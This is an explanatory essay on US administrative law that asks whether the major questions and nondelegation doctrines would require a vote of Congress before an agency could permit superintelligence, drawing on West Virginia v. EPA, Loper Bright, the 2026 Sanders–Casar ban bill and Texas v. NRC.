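# Must Congress Approve Superintelligence? The Major Questions and Nondelegation Doctrines

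## The two doctrines and what it means to permit superintelligence

The major questions doctrine and the nondelegation doctrine are rules of United States law about who may make very large public decisions. Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly gave it that power. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its power to make laws. Both reflect the opening of Article I of the Constitution, which places all federal legislative power in Congress. The leading cases concern tobacco, evictions, vaccines and power plants, not computers.

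The doctrines matter to artificial intelligence because people disagree about who should decide whether anyone may build superintelligence, an AI system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban it, amid calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced development, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Congress has not passed their bill, and may not pass a similar one before a company or government department is ready to try building superintelligence. The question is whether the two doctrines already have part of the bill's effect, by preventing any agency or President from permitting superintelligence until Congress votes.

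### Statutes, agencies and courts

Congress makes a statute when the House and the Senate pass the same text and the President signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber vote to override his veto. "A vote of Congress" therefore takes more than a majority in each chamber. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Democratic majorities elected in November to press for rules on the most capable AI models, but questions how much will become law while Republicans hold the White House.

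Congress cannot run power-plant inspections or drug trials itself, so it passes statutes that assign such work to agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Commerce Department, and the Food and Drug Administration. This grant of power is called a delegation. An agency can then issue regulations that bind the public much as a statute does, but only if a statute authorizes them, however wise the regulations may be. As the Supreme Court put it in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), "Agencies have only those powers given to them by Congress."

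A court can strike down an agency rule that Congress has not authorized. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies operate, directs judges to set aside agency action that is "not in accordance with law". The judge compares what the agency did with what Congress let it do, and does not rule on the merits of the policy. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped evictions across most of the country, relying on a power to adopt measures needed to prevent the spread of disease. Fewer evictions may well have slowed infection, but the Supreme Court ruled against the agency in 2021 because it did not believe that Congress had meant this power to reach the rental market, and because Congress had declined to extend an earlier moratorium.

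### A rule for reading statutes and a limit on Congress

The eviction case applied the major questions doctrine, a way of reading statutes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Major Questions Doctrine* (2022), the Court has rejected an agency's claim of power when the power concerns an issue of vast economic and political significance and Congress has not clearly granted it. The Court applied this reasoning when the Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate tobacco under its authority over "drugs" and "devices", and again when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration required 84 million workers to get a COVID-19 vaccine or take weekly tests. In both cases the statute could have been read to cover the agency's action, but the Court required clearer authorization. Congress can provide that authorization at any time by passing a plainer statute.

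The nondelegation doctrine limits Congress itself, so a plainer statute does not cure a violation. Congress may let others fill in a scheme it has designed, but the statute must contain what courts call an intelligible principle, a standard that guides whoever uses the power. The National Constitution Center, an educational body, observes that the Supreme Court has allowed a great deal of delegation on those terms, though individual Justices have wanted a much stricter limit.

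A law can raise a problem under one doctrine but not the other. Suppose Congress enacted a single sentence allowing the Secretary of Commerce to license superintelligence whenever he likes. Congress would clearly have granted the power, so the major questions doctrine would present no obstacle, but the sentence gives the Secretary no standard and invites a nondelegation challenge. A detailed product safety statute that is full of standards but never mentions AI would raise no nondelegation problem, but a Secretary who used it to license superintelligence would still face the objection that Congress had not granted that power. Justice Neil Gorsuch made the same distinction in the vaccine case. Even if Congress had clearly authorized the mandate, he argued, the grant would probably have been unconstitutional because nothing in the statute meaningfully restricted the agency.

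Gorsuch also thinks the doctrines share a purpose. In his view, courts insist on clear authorization to protect the constitutional rule that Congress makes the laws, just as they insist on clear words before they read a statute to apply retroactively. Chief Justice John Roberts has also given a practical reason, that legislators do not usually hide enormous grants of power in vague or minor provisions. The Justices have not settled the matter. When the Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that an emergency-powers statute does not let the President impose tariffs, the six Justices in the majority split sharply over the major questions doctrine's role, as Arnold & Porter (2026) reported.

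The Court has also not settled the doctrine's limits. The Congressional Research Service notes that no decision explains exactly when a question becomes major or what words count as clear. An issue's size alone has not always been enough. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the agency invoked the doctrine to argue that it had no power over greenhouse gases from cars, and lost. The Service also left open whether Congress can authorize an agency in advance to handle major issues that nobody foresaw when the statute passed. That gap is serious for superintelligence, because the statutes most likely to come up in an argument about it are older than the technology.

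### *West Virginia v. EPA*

A majority of the Supreme Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in *West Virginia v. EPA*, on 30 June 2022. The dispute was about the meaning of a few words in section 111 of the Clean Air Act, which lets EPA limit pollution from categories of industrial plant. The limit must reflect what a plant could achieve through the "best system of emission reduction" that the agency finds "adequately demonstrated", after weighing cost, energy needs and other effects on health and the environment. For existing plants, the States write the rules under subsection 111(d), but EPA decides how much pollution must be cut.

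Subsection 111(d) covers only pollutants that the Act's other main programmes do not. In 45 years EPA had used it a handful of times, for pollutants such as acid mist from sulfuric acid production and gases from landfills. Each time, the "system" was a device or practice that made the plant itself run more cleanly, such as a filter or a flare.

In October 2015 EPA read the same words more broadly. Its Clean Power Plan, a rule on carbon dioxide from existing power plants, had three "building blocks". One followed the old pattern and asked coal plants to burn their coal more efficiently. EPA calculated that this would achieve little, so the other two shifted electricity production from coal to natural gas, and from both to new sources such as wind and solar. An operator could comply by producing less, by building or investing in cleaner plants, or by buying credits from cleaner producers in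 a trading scheme. It could not comply just by improving its own coal plant, because EPA had set the limits too low for any existing coal plant to reach that way. EPA projected that coal would supply 27% of the nation's electricity by 2030, down from 38% in 2014. It also projected billions of dollars in costs, the closure of dozens of coal plants and the loss of tens of thousands of jobs.

The plan never took effect. Twenty-seven States and many companies sued on the day EPA issued it, and the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016. After a change of President, EPA repealed the plan in 2019 on the ground that it went beyond the agency's authority. A federal appeals court threw out the repeal in January 2021, and several States and coal companies took the case to the Supreme Court.

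They won by six votes to three. Roberts wrote the opinion, joined by Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett. He conceded that, by dictionary definitions, a shift from coal to wind could count as a "system" that reduces emissions. In an ordinary case, a court would look for the best reading of the words in their context. But in extraordinary cases, he wrote, the history, breadth, and economic and political significance of the power an agency claims give judges reason to hesitate. The agency then needs more than a plausible reading and must point to "clear congressional authorization".

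Roberts gave several reasons for treating the case as extraordinary. EPA claimed to have found a sweeping new power in an old and little-used provision, and the power was different in kind from any it had used under Section 111. EPA had based earlier rules on how cleanly a given plant could run, but in the Clean Power Plan it decided how much coal the country should burn. By the same reasoning, it could have pushed coal plants to stop generating altogether. EPA also had little claim to special expertise, since it had told Congress in a funding request that forecasting trends across the electricity system required skills its regulatory work had not traditionally needed. Finally, Congress had considered and rejected carbon-trading bills more than once.

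In response, the government could offer only the word "system", which Roberts called "an empty vessel" when taken out of context. When Congress wanted emissions trading, as in the Act's acid rain programme, it had provided for it explicitly, as a way of meeting a limit Congress had already set.

The holding is narrower than its reputation suggests. The majority decided only that Section 111(d) did not authorize this plan, and left open whether a "system" could ever reach beyond the individual plant. It also did not require Congress to choose the nation's energy mix itself. Roberts wrote that a decision of such magnitude "rests with Congress itself, or an agency acting pursuant to a clear delegation". This weakens the case as support for requiring a congressional vote on superintelligence, because a statute that clearly gave the decision to a regulator would satisfy the major questions doctrine,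 even if Congress never voted on any particular AI system.

Gorsuch, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, added a list of signs that a question is major. An agency may be trying to resolve a matter of great political significance or end an earnest national debate, it may seek to regulate a significant portion of the economy or force private parties to spend billions, or it may intrude on a field that belongs to state law. He said the list might be incomplete. Later courts have no fixed formula, and a lawyer can use the same list to argue either that a new subject is major or that it is not.

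Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Stephen Breyer and Sonia Sotomayor. She argued that a word can be broad without being vague. Congress had limited EPA to the best available "technology" in neighbouring provisions but not in Section 111. She thought the omission was deliberate, because legislators know they cannot foresee every problem and want an expert agency to be able to address new and large ones. She also noted that market forces alone had since brought the power industry to the plan's national target, which makes the plan look less revolutionary than the majority supposed. Her case on the meaning of "system" is strong, and Roberts hardly contested it. They disagreed over whether a broad grant is enough when the stakes are very high, and lower courts have to follow the majority's answer.

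### *Loper Bright* and ambiguous statutes

Two years later, agencies lost an advantage in ordinary cases too. Since *Chevron* (1984), courts had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even when the judges would have read it differently. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and required judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still learn from an agency's experience, and they still defer to its findings of fact and to its policy choices within its legal authority. Congress can still expressly grant an agency discretion, by letting it define a term or act where it finds action "appropriate". But an agency that reads an ambiguous statute to cover AI can no longer expect courts to defer to that reading, whether or not the question is a major one.

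### Three ways to permit superintelligence

Bills define superintelligence differently. The Sanders and Casar proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The second criterion broadens the category to include systems with a few catastrophic abilities and otherwise modest ones, which few people would call superintelligent. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, may meet neither criterion, but legal arguments will reach them first because companies are building them now.

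The word "permit" is harder to define. In everyday speech, a government permits whatever it fails to stop. If a company trains a superintelligent system and no official intervenes, the government has permitted it in that sense, but it has exercised no power. American law generally leaves people free to do what no law forbids, so the company needs nobody's consent, and there is no agency act for a judge to compare with a statute. This section uses the term "inaction" for this kind of permission.

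Formal permission is an official act, such as a licence, waiver or exemption, that lets someone do what would otherwise be unlawful. It is possible only where a prohibition or requirement already exists, and the agency needs statutory authority to lift it. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), for example, the Supreme Court refused to let the Federal Communications Commission excuse certain telephone companies from filing their rates, because the agency's power to "modify" the requirement did not extend that far.

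The Sanders and Casar bill would require companies to get government authorization to develop or distribute advanced models above a certain level, as described in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would oversee them. The bill as reported would permanently ban superintelligence, so no official could license it, and anyone who wanted to build it lawfully would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

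The government might also build the system itself or buy it from a contractor. The legal test is then whether Congress has authorized the programme and provided the money, since the Constitution requires an appropriation before money can leave the Treasury. This case is quite unlike the Clean Power Plan because an agency that spends money on its own project isn't regulating anyone.

Private developers may currently pursue superintelligence because the federal government has not acted to prevent it. No known federal statute required a licence to build a frontier model as of mid-November 2026. On 18 November, Crowell & Moring still described safety requirements for such models as bills, with support in both parties, that the incoming Congress might take up. The firm expected at most a move to restrict AI chip exports before that Congress convenes in January 2027. Bills that have not passed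 by then, including the Sanders and Casar bill, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The President has not required a licence either. The Standard reported that Executive Order 14409 includes measures on national-security risks but rules out mandatory licensing before a new model's release.

### Four positions

Those who say Congress must approve superintelligence first argue that allowing it is about as large a decision as a government can make, and that no agency or President may make it under statutes written for other purposes. Their most direct opponents answer that the doctrines restrain regulators, not developers, so a company needs no permission to build superintelligence, and an agency would need clear authority to stop it. Defenders of executive power maintain that existing statutes, including those on defence and commerce, already give the executive branch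 all the authority it needs. A more sceptical group, some of whom would like Congress to decide, considers the doctrines a poor basis for requiring its approval, because judges apply them unpredictably and could turn them against the safety rules that supporters of that requirement want.

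## The case that Congress must approve first

Supporters of a vote can turn the major questions doctrine into a legal argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agency that officially permits a company to build superintelligence is using power that Congress delegated to it.
2. Permitting superintelligence is a decision of vast economic and political significance.
3. No existing statute clearly gives an agency the power to make that decision.
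4. An agency therefore may not give the permission alone, and Congress must first pass a statute that clearly allows it.

This section reconstructs the argument from the cases. Writers on AI and the major questions doctrine have usually had the opposite worry. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation*, for example, raises the concern that courts will use the doctrine to block federal rules on AI companies. Legislators who want Congress to decide about superintelligence argue mainly from democratic principle.

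### A hypothetical order

Suppose an existing rule forbids a company from training a system that its engineers expect to exceed humans in most domains, so the company applies to the Commerce Department for permission. Such a system would meet the definition in the Sanders and Casar bill, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Secretary of Commerce issues an order allowing that one company to proceed, relying on a statute that Congress passed decades ago with other technologies in mind.

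No such order exists. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A company that declines to take part breaks no rule, so officials have nothing to waive.

The first premise is easy to accept in the example, because the Secretary's order changes what the company may lawfully do and only a statute can give him the power to change it. Lawyers disagree, however, about whether the major questions doctrine covers an order that frees a company. The third premise depends on whether any existing statute is broad enough to authorize the order, and defenders of executive power believe that some are. Much of the rest of the argument depends on whether the order raises a major question.

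### The signs of a major question

In the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. EPA*, Roberts and Gorsuch relied on many of the same facts but used them at different steps. Roberts treated the statute's age and EPA's lack of expertise as reasons to be sceptical from the start. Gorsuch used only his three signs (political significance, share of the economy and intrusion on state law) to decide whether the question was major, then considered the statute's age and the agency's expertise to decide whether Congress had clearly granted the power. Under his approach, age and expertise support the third premise more than the second. A judge reviewing the Commerce order would probably consider all five facts.

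Political significance is the easiest to show. Gorsuch looked for an "earnest and profound debate across the country". The Court had found one over assisted suicide in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), when the Attorney General tried to stop doctors from prescribing drugs for it while some States were considering whether to allow it. The debate about superintelligence is at least as sharp. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison for violators and compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, and that possible 2028 presidential candidates have hurried to publish AI plans.

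A President's intervention may also underline how significant a regulation is, according to an earlier opinion by Justice Brett Kavanaugh that Gorsuch cited. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and that "We will only encourage superintelligence". If his Commerce Department later described its order as routine licensing, a challenger would quote both remarks. But they are weaker evidence than they look because, as Common Dreams pointed out, Trump seemed to be using "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general.

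Congress had rejected carbon-trading bills before EPA adopted its plan, but it has not voted down a bill to let Commerce license superintelligence, so a challenger could not argue that Commerce had claimed by order a power Congress had voted to deny it. The pending bills would ban superintelligence, and both were still in committee in November 2026, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. If they lapse, Commerce might point out that Congress has declined to ban superintelligence. That would not help it much, since a legislature can leave an activity alone without giving any official the power to license it.

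### The sums of money

Economic significance is harder to measure, because the Court has treated very different sums as major. In the power-plant case, billions of dollars in compliance costs were enough. In the eviction case, the Court used the nearly $50 billion that Congress had provided in emergency rental aid as a rough measure of the moratorium's impact. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court refused to let the Education Department cancel $430 billion in student loans under a power to "waive or modify" the rules of aid programmes.

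The Supreme Court's tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), involved much more money. Roberts cited the government's own projections that the tariffs would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion and that trade agreements reached because of them could be worth $15 trillion. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined this part of his opinion, so it is a plurality opinion, with fewer than the five votes needed to bind lower courts. In the same part, the three Justices rejected the idea that a question can be too large for the major questions doctrine.

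AI spending is well within this range. In November 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and that he expected it to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. One company's planned spending was more than three times the student debt in *Nebraska* and about a third of the deficit reduction projected from the tariffs. Its revenue was less than half the figure in the eviction case, but the industry has grown since then.

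These sums are not quite comparable, because the figures in the earlier cases estimated the effects of the government's action, while OpenAI made its plans without any federal order. Much of OpenAI's planned spending will also go to ordinary products rather than superintelligence. A judge would want to know what difference Commerce made by clearing this particular training run, and any answer would be speculative. That might not matter much, because the Court has accepted projections before, including EPA's forecasts for a plan that never took effect.

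The Court has never set a threshold in dollars, jobs or share of national output, so no figure can prove that a question is major. But it would be hard to argue that the sums in AI are too small.

Commerce would do better to argue that it had only cleared a training run, and that any later effect on jobs or markets was incidental. It could rely on the distinction Roberts drew in the power-plant case between causing coal to lose some business incidentally and announcing what coal's market share must be. Roberts was answering Kagan, who argued that EPA had always influenced the country's mix of energy sources, because every pollution rule that raises a coal plant's costs takes some business away from coal.

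The company's own description of the system weakens that defence. If the company expects the system to outperform people in most domains, large effects on work and business are a foreseeable result of building it, and perhaps the main reason to do so. This objection is stronger when the order lets the company sell the system than when it covers only training. A trained system that stays in the laboratory has little effect on the economy, though it might still pose the safety risks that make the decision so controversial.

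### State law, old statutes and expertise

Intrusion on state law is the weakest sign. The eviction moratorium displaced state and local housing law, and states have traditionally regulated electricity companies. They have no comparable history of regulating how companies train computer systems, and an order clearing one training run would not displace a state law by itself. The sign would be stronger if Commerce also claimed to override state safety rules. States are showing more interest in writing such rules, and the Los Angeles Times reported that Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI in September 2026. Gorsuch did not say every sign must be present. He found all of them in the Clean Power Plan, which he called "a relatively easy case", so a case with fewer signs might still qualify.

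The statute's age counts against Commerce, but perhaps less than it first appears. Gorsuch considered it a warning sign when an agency uses an old statute about one problem to solve a new and different one. The workplace safety law behind the vaccine mandate was about half a century old and dealt with conditions specific to workplaces, while the pandemic threatened society at large. The Secretary's statute in the example is also decades old, and he would be applying it to something that did not exist when Congress passed it.

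Gorsuch accepted, however, that legislators sometimes write statutes that apply to situations nobody expected. Because any new technology will be new to an old statute, the better test is whether the agency is claiming a new kind of power, as EPA did in the power-plant case. In the tariff case, Presidents had often used the emergency-powers statute to block transactions with foreigners, but in half a century none had used it to impose a tariff. If Commerce had spent decades deciding which companies could work with dangerous technologies, it could say it was only applying a familiar power to a new subject, but if it had never licensed research of any kind, it would be in much the same position as EPA.

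The Commerce Department's expertise is also mixed evidence of its authority. The department includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, so its staff may be better able than staff at most agencies to judge how a system behaves. But the Secretary would also have to decide whether the country should accept the risks of superintelligence for its benefits, and skill in testing models does not answer that question. Roberts made a similar point about EPA, which knew a great deal about pollution but claimed the right to balance "the many vital considerations of national policy" in deciding how Americans get their energy.

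The order might be struck down even if Commerce knew more about AI than any other department. Gorsuch read Kagan's dissent to suggest that the major questions doctrine applies only when an agency acts outside its field. He disagreed, citing an 1897 case in which the Court refused to let the Interstate Commerce Commission set railroad rates, although railroads were the Commission's field. The Court called rate-setting "a power of supreme delicacy and importance" and would not presume from doubtful language that Congress had granted it to the Commission.

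### Whether significance is enough

Some lawyers think the second premise, even if true, would not trigger the doctrine. Gorod, Frazelle and Rowell (2023) argue that economic and political significance, however great, is never enough by itself, and that other facts must also show that the agency is trying to fundamentally alter and expand its authority.

The majority opinion in the power-plant case supports them, because Roberts did not rely on significance alone. He described the problem the doctrine addresses as agencies claiming highly consequential power "beyond what Congress could reasonably be understood to have granted". Parts of Gorsuch's broader concurrence read as if any one of his signs could be enough, but only Alito joined it.

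If Gorod and colleagues are right, a challenger must also show that Commerce is claiming a kind of power it did not have before. The second premise then depends on the statute behind the order, so it overlaps with the third. A Secretary who relied on a general product safety law would probably lose, while one who relied on a long-established power to license dangerous technology might persuade a court that clear authorization is not required.

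### Why elected representatives should decide

The reasons behind the doctrine do not depend on these details. Roberts wrote that Congress would probably want to make the "basic and consequential tradeoffs" of energy policy itself. Gorsuch argued that this matters because the framers of the Constitution believed elected representatives would make fairer laws than unaccountable ministers would. In his view, they also made lawmaking difficult on purpose, so that a bill would usually need broad support and people with different views could help shape it. He added that such laws are more likely to last. If agencies could make law as they liked, he argued, the law would follow the current President's wishes, change with each administration, and benefit powerful interest groups.

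These reasons apply strongly to the Commerce order. Someone has to weigh new medicines and faster growth against lost jobs and, if the warnings are right, the danger of losing control of the system. Scientists can estimate the risks, but they have no special authority to decide which risks everyone else should bear. The few companies with the most to gain would also supply much of the information that officials used. The case for broad agreement is stronger still because the decision may be hard to reverse. A new administration repealed the Clean Power Plan, but a future one may not be able to undo the release of a superintelligent system.

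One of Gorsuch's reasons fits less well. He wrote that the framers made lawmaking difficult because the power to regulate private conduct can threaten individual liberty. An order that frees a company from a restriction does not threaten the company's liberty, so people who want it to go ahead can cite the same passage too.

The political argument for a vote in Congress does not depend on the legal one. A court might find an old statute clear enough to authorize the project, or might dismiss the lawsuit because the plaintiff had not suffered the kind of injury needed to sue. The company might also need no permission, as is true today. In any of these situations the project could lawfully continue, but people could still object that a Secretary or a chief executive had made a choice that belonged to their representatives.

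The Statement on Superintelligence makes a similar appeal to public consent. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, launched it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and figures as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

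The institute released a US poll with the Statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because the other 95% may include people who were undecided or who wanted development to continue under regulation. The 64% figure is better evidence for the Statement, though it comes from an organization that was campaigning for the prohibition.

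The Statement does not mention Congress or any other way to establish that the public has agreed. An Act of Congress is an obvious candidate because the United States has no national referendums. Unlike a poll, it would bind companies, and legislators would have to vote on the record. But it is an imperfect measure of public support. A party with narrow majorities could approve superintelligence against the wishes of most voters, or a minority of senators could use the filibuster to block it when most voters wanted it. The signatories are also right to want the prohibition first, because while the law leaves companies free to build superintelligence, Congress can let it happen by never voting.

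Sanders and Casar link the public's choice more directly to Congress. In a statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Sanders said that people in America and throughout the world "must determine that future", and Casar said that Congress should immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control. But they want Congress to ban superintelligence, and they have not proposed a procedure for approving particular projects.

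The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, has proposed such a procedure for the government's own use of AI. Congress would first prohibit certain uses. An agency that wanted an exception would describe the system to Congress in detail, including its safeguards, its authorized users and what they could do with it. After negotiations, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill allowing only that deployment. The institute compares this with the Senate's role in confirming senior officials. The proposal does not cover private developers, but Congress could adapt it to them. In that version, the Secretary of Commerce would send his order to Congress as a recommendation, and the company could not start training until the bill became law.

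Some people who take the danger seriously would rather leave the decision to the executive. *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, in The New Republic, argues that the national security state should decide whether there is to be "god-like AI", as a defensible use of the President's war power. It cites Albert Einstein's appeal to President Franklin Roosevelt as precedent. A President can act faster than Congress and keep secrets more easily. But secrecy would also keep the public from knowing what it was being asked to accept, which is a serious drawback if the aim is public consent.

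Even a successful lawsuit would not make Congress vote. If judges struck down the Commerce order, the training would remain forbidden and Congress could ignore the matter. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicts that the major questions doctrine will mainly deregulate and will not get Congress to make the major value judgments itself. It proposes a fast-track procedure like the one in the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress overturn agency rules by a simplified vote. After a court struck down a rule under the doctrine, Congress could pass a joint resolution giving the agency the power it had claimed, and senators could not filibuster it. If the procedure also covered orders, Congress could vote quickly on the permission that the Secretary had tried to give. But bare majorities in both chambers, with the President's signature, could then approve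 superintelligence with less of the broad agreement that Gorsuch valued.

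## The case that the doctrines restrain regulators, not developers

The argument for a congressional vote starts with a company that needs the Commerce Department's consent. Opponents reply that no company needs it, because private conduct is lawful until a legislature, or an agency it has empowered, forbids it. A company that trains a superintelligent system with its own money, staff and computers uses no power delegated by Congress, so neither doctrine applies to it.

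On this view, the doctrines make superintelligence harder to stop. If the Commerce Department issued a rule that barred companies from training such a system, a company would sue and could argue that the decision belonged to Congress, citing the national debate, the trillions of dollars at stake and the age of the statute. The more important superintelligence seems, the clearer the statute an agency needs before it can forbid it, so the company would win if Congress did nothing.

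Gorsuch's concern for individual liberty fits poorly with the demand for a vote, but it supports this position well, because if Congress lacks the votes to forbid something, people remain free to do it.

Federal policy also leaves developers alone, at least formally. In Executive Order 14409, Trump ruled out mandatory licensing and disclaimed any authority to create it, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). He had already revoked President Biden's 2023 order, which imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts. He could do so without Congress because one President's order does not bind the next.

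In practice, developers are less free than this suggests. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's review of new models as a de facto licensing system and notes that officials had not published its framework. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*). OpenAI complied but objected to the process becoming a long-term default. A company that refused such a request might lose contracts or goodwill, but it would not break the law, and officials who later dropped the request would not be granting a permission that a court could review.

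### Rules that may not survive a lawsuit

Most of the Supreme Court's major questions cases have involved burdens that an agency or a President imposed on groups such as tobacco companies, landlords, employers, power companies and importers. In a 2023 Brookings warning about AI, two former Federal Communications Commission (FCC) officials expected this pattern to continue. They considered a 158-page bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham to create a Digital Consumer Protection Commission with duties on transparency, competition, privacy and national security. Even with such a detailed bill, they wrote, nobody knew whether the commission's important decisions would survive a major questions challenge, because the Court reserves the doctrine for "extraordinary cases" and every litigant says his case is extraordinary.

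They worried that the uncertainty would discourage investment in companies willing to meet higher standards, even before any court ruled. Congress could remove the uncertainty by writing an explicit statute, but they had helped negotiate the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and knew how hard that was. Justice Antonin Scalia called that Act a model of ambiguity, and in their experience the ambiguity secured enough votes to pass it. They thought the best outcome would be for the Court to limit or reverse the doctrine. In the meantime, they recommended that agencies buy AI only from companies that kept certain safety commitments, an alternative they considered underrated. That might influence a company that sells to the government, but a company with enough private customers could ignore it.

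The former officials' warning has held up well, except for their suggestion, made with some irony, that the Court used the doctrine only against Democratic policies. The 2026 tariff ruling makes that harder to believe, although only three of the six Justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. *Loper Bright* has strengthened the rest of their case. A later Brookings piece, *As technology races forward the ability to deal with it races in*, argues that *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright* together have severely weakened the agencies that would be first to deal with AI.

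*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin 2026, in Just Security) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government with a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. An agency can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. An effective rule would therefore have to apply before release, and an agency that requires approval before release is claiming a very broad power. Unless a statute plainly grants that power, the major questions doctrine gives developers a strong defence.

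The First Amendment is another obstacle for regulators, because American courts are deeply suspicious of any requirement to get official approval before publishing. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but recommends First Amendment protections in any licensing system. A clear statute would overcome the major questions objection but not a constitutional one, so even Congress is constrained here. Joe Khawam argues that export controls can work on the supply of computing power but meet legal and practical obstacles when the government applies them to weights, according to *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle* in Dog Shirt Daily, a newsletter that digests articles from the legal site Lawfare. The administration has not tried very hard to regulate weights. Its voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models,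 including capable Chinese ones that American companies use, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

The doctrine helps a developer only if the developer goes to court, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may obey an order it could defeat there. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI company Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He cited export-control laws that cover civilian technology useful to an adversary's military intelligence. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. It called the order disproportionate but negotiated with Commerce, which lifted the controls within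 three weeks. No judge decided whether Lutnick had the power he claimed.

### When an agency's permission goes too far

The position is weaker as a general account of the doctrine, because courts have also struck down permissions. A licence to store nuclear waste is one of the clearest examples.

American reactors produce spent fuel that stays dangerous for thousands of years, and the country has no permanent place to put it. In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress made the federal government responsible for building an underground repository, and in 1987 it chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada fought the project for decades, and the repository never opened. A private company, Interim Storage Partners, proposed to store the fuel temporarily in Andrews County, in the west Texas oilfields. In September 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave it a 40-year licence for up to 5,000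 metric tons of spent fuel, which the company planned to expand to 40,000.

Texas had just passed a law against such storage. The state and a local landowner, Fasken Land and Minerals, challenged the licence in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The Commission relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which lets it license people to possess the nuclear materials that spent fuel contains.

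In August 2023, in *Texas v. NRC*, a three-judge panel ruled against the Commission. Judge James Ho wrote that the 1954 Act allows those licences only for particular purposes, such as research, and that none covers storing spent fuel at a private site away from a reactor. He also held that the 1982 Act's plan was to keep the fuel at the reactors or at federal sites until the repository opened. Even if the statutes had been ambiguous, he added, the court would not have deferred to the Commission, because what to do with nuclear waste is a major question. The country had argued about it for half a century, and Congress had called it a matter of major public concern. In March 2024 the Fifth Circuit threw out a similar licence for a site in New Mexico.

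Two other appeals courts had read the statutes the opposite way from the Fifth Circuit. In *Bullcreek v. NRC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that the 1954 Act lets the NRC license private storage away from reactors and that the 1982 Act did not take this power away. The Tenth Circuit accepted that reading the same year, in a case about Utah's attempts to block a storage site on the Skull Valley Goshute reservation. Neither court discussed the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court had not yet named, so neither decided whether a licence can raise a major question.

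The Fifth Circuit's ruling is a weak precedent. The Commission's regulations for this kind of storage date from 1980, so the Commission was not claiming a newly discovered power, unlike EPA in *West Virginia*. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2025 because the challengers had no right to sue, without deciding whether the licence was lawful. Ho's reasoning is no longer binding, but judges who find it persuasive may still adopt it.

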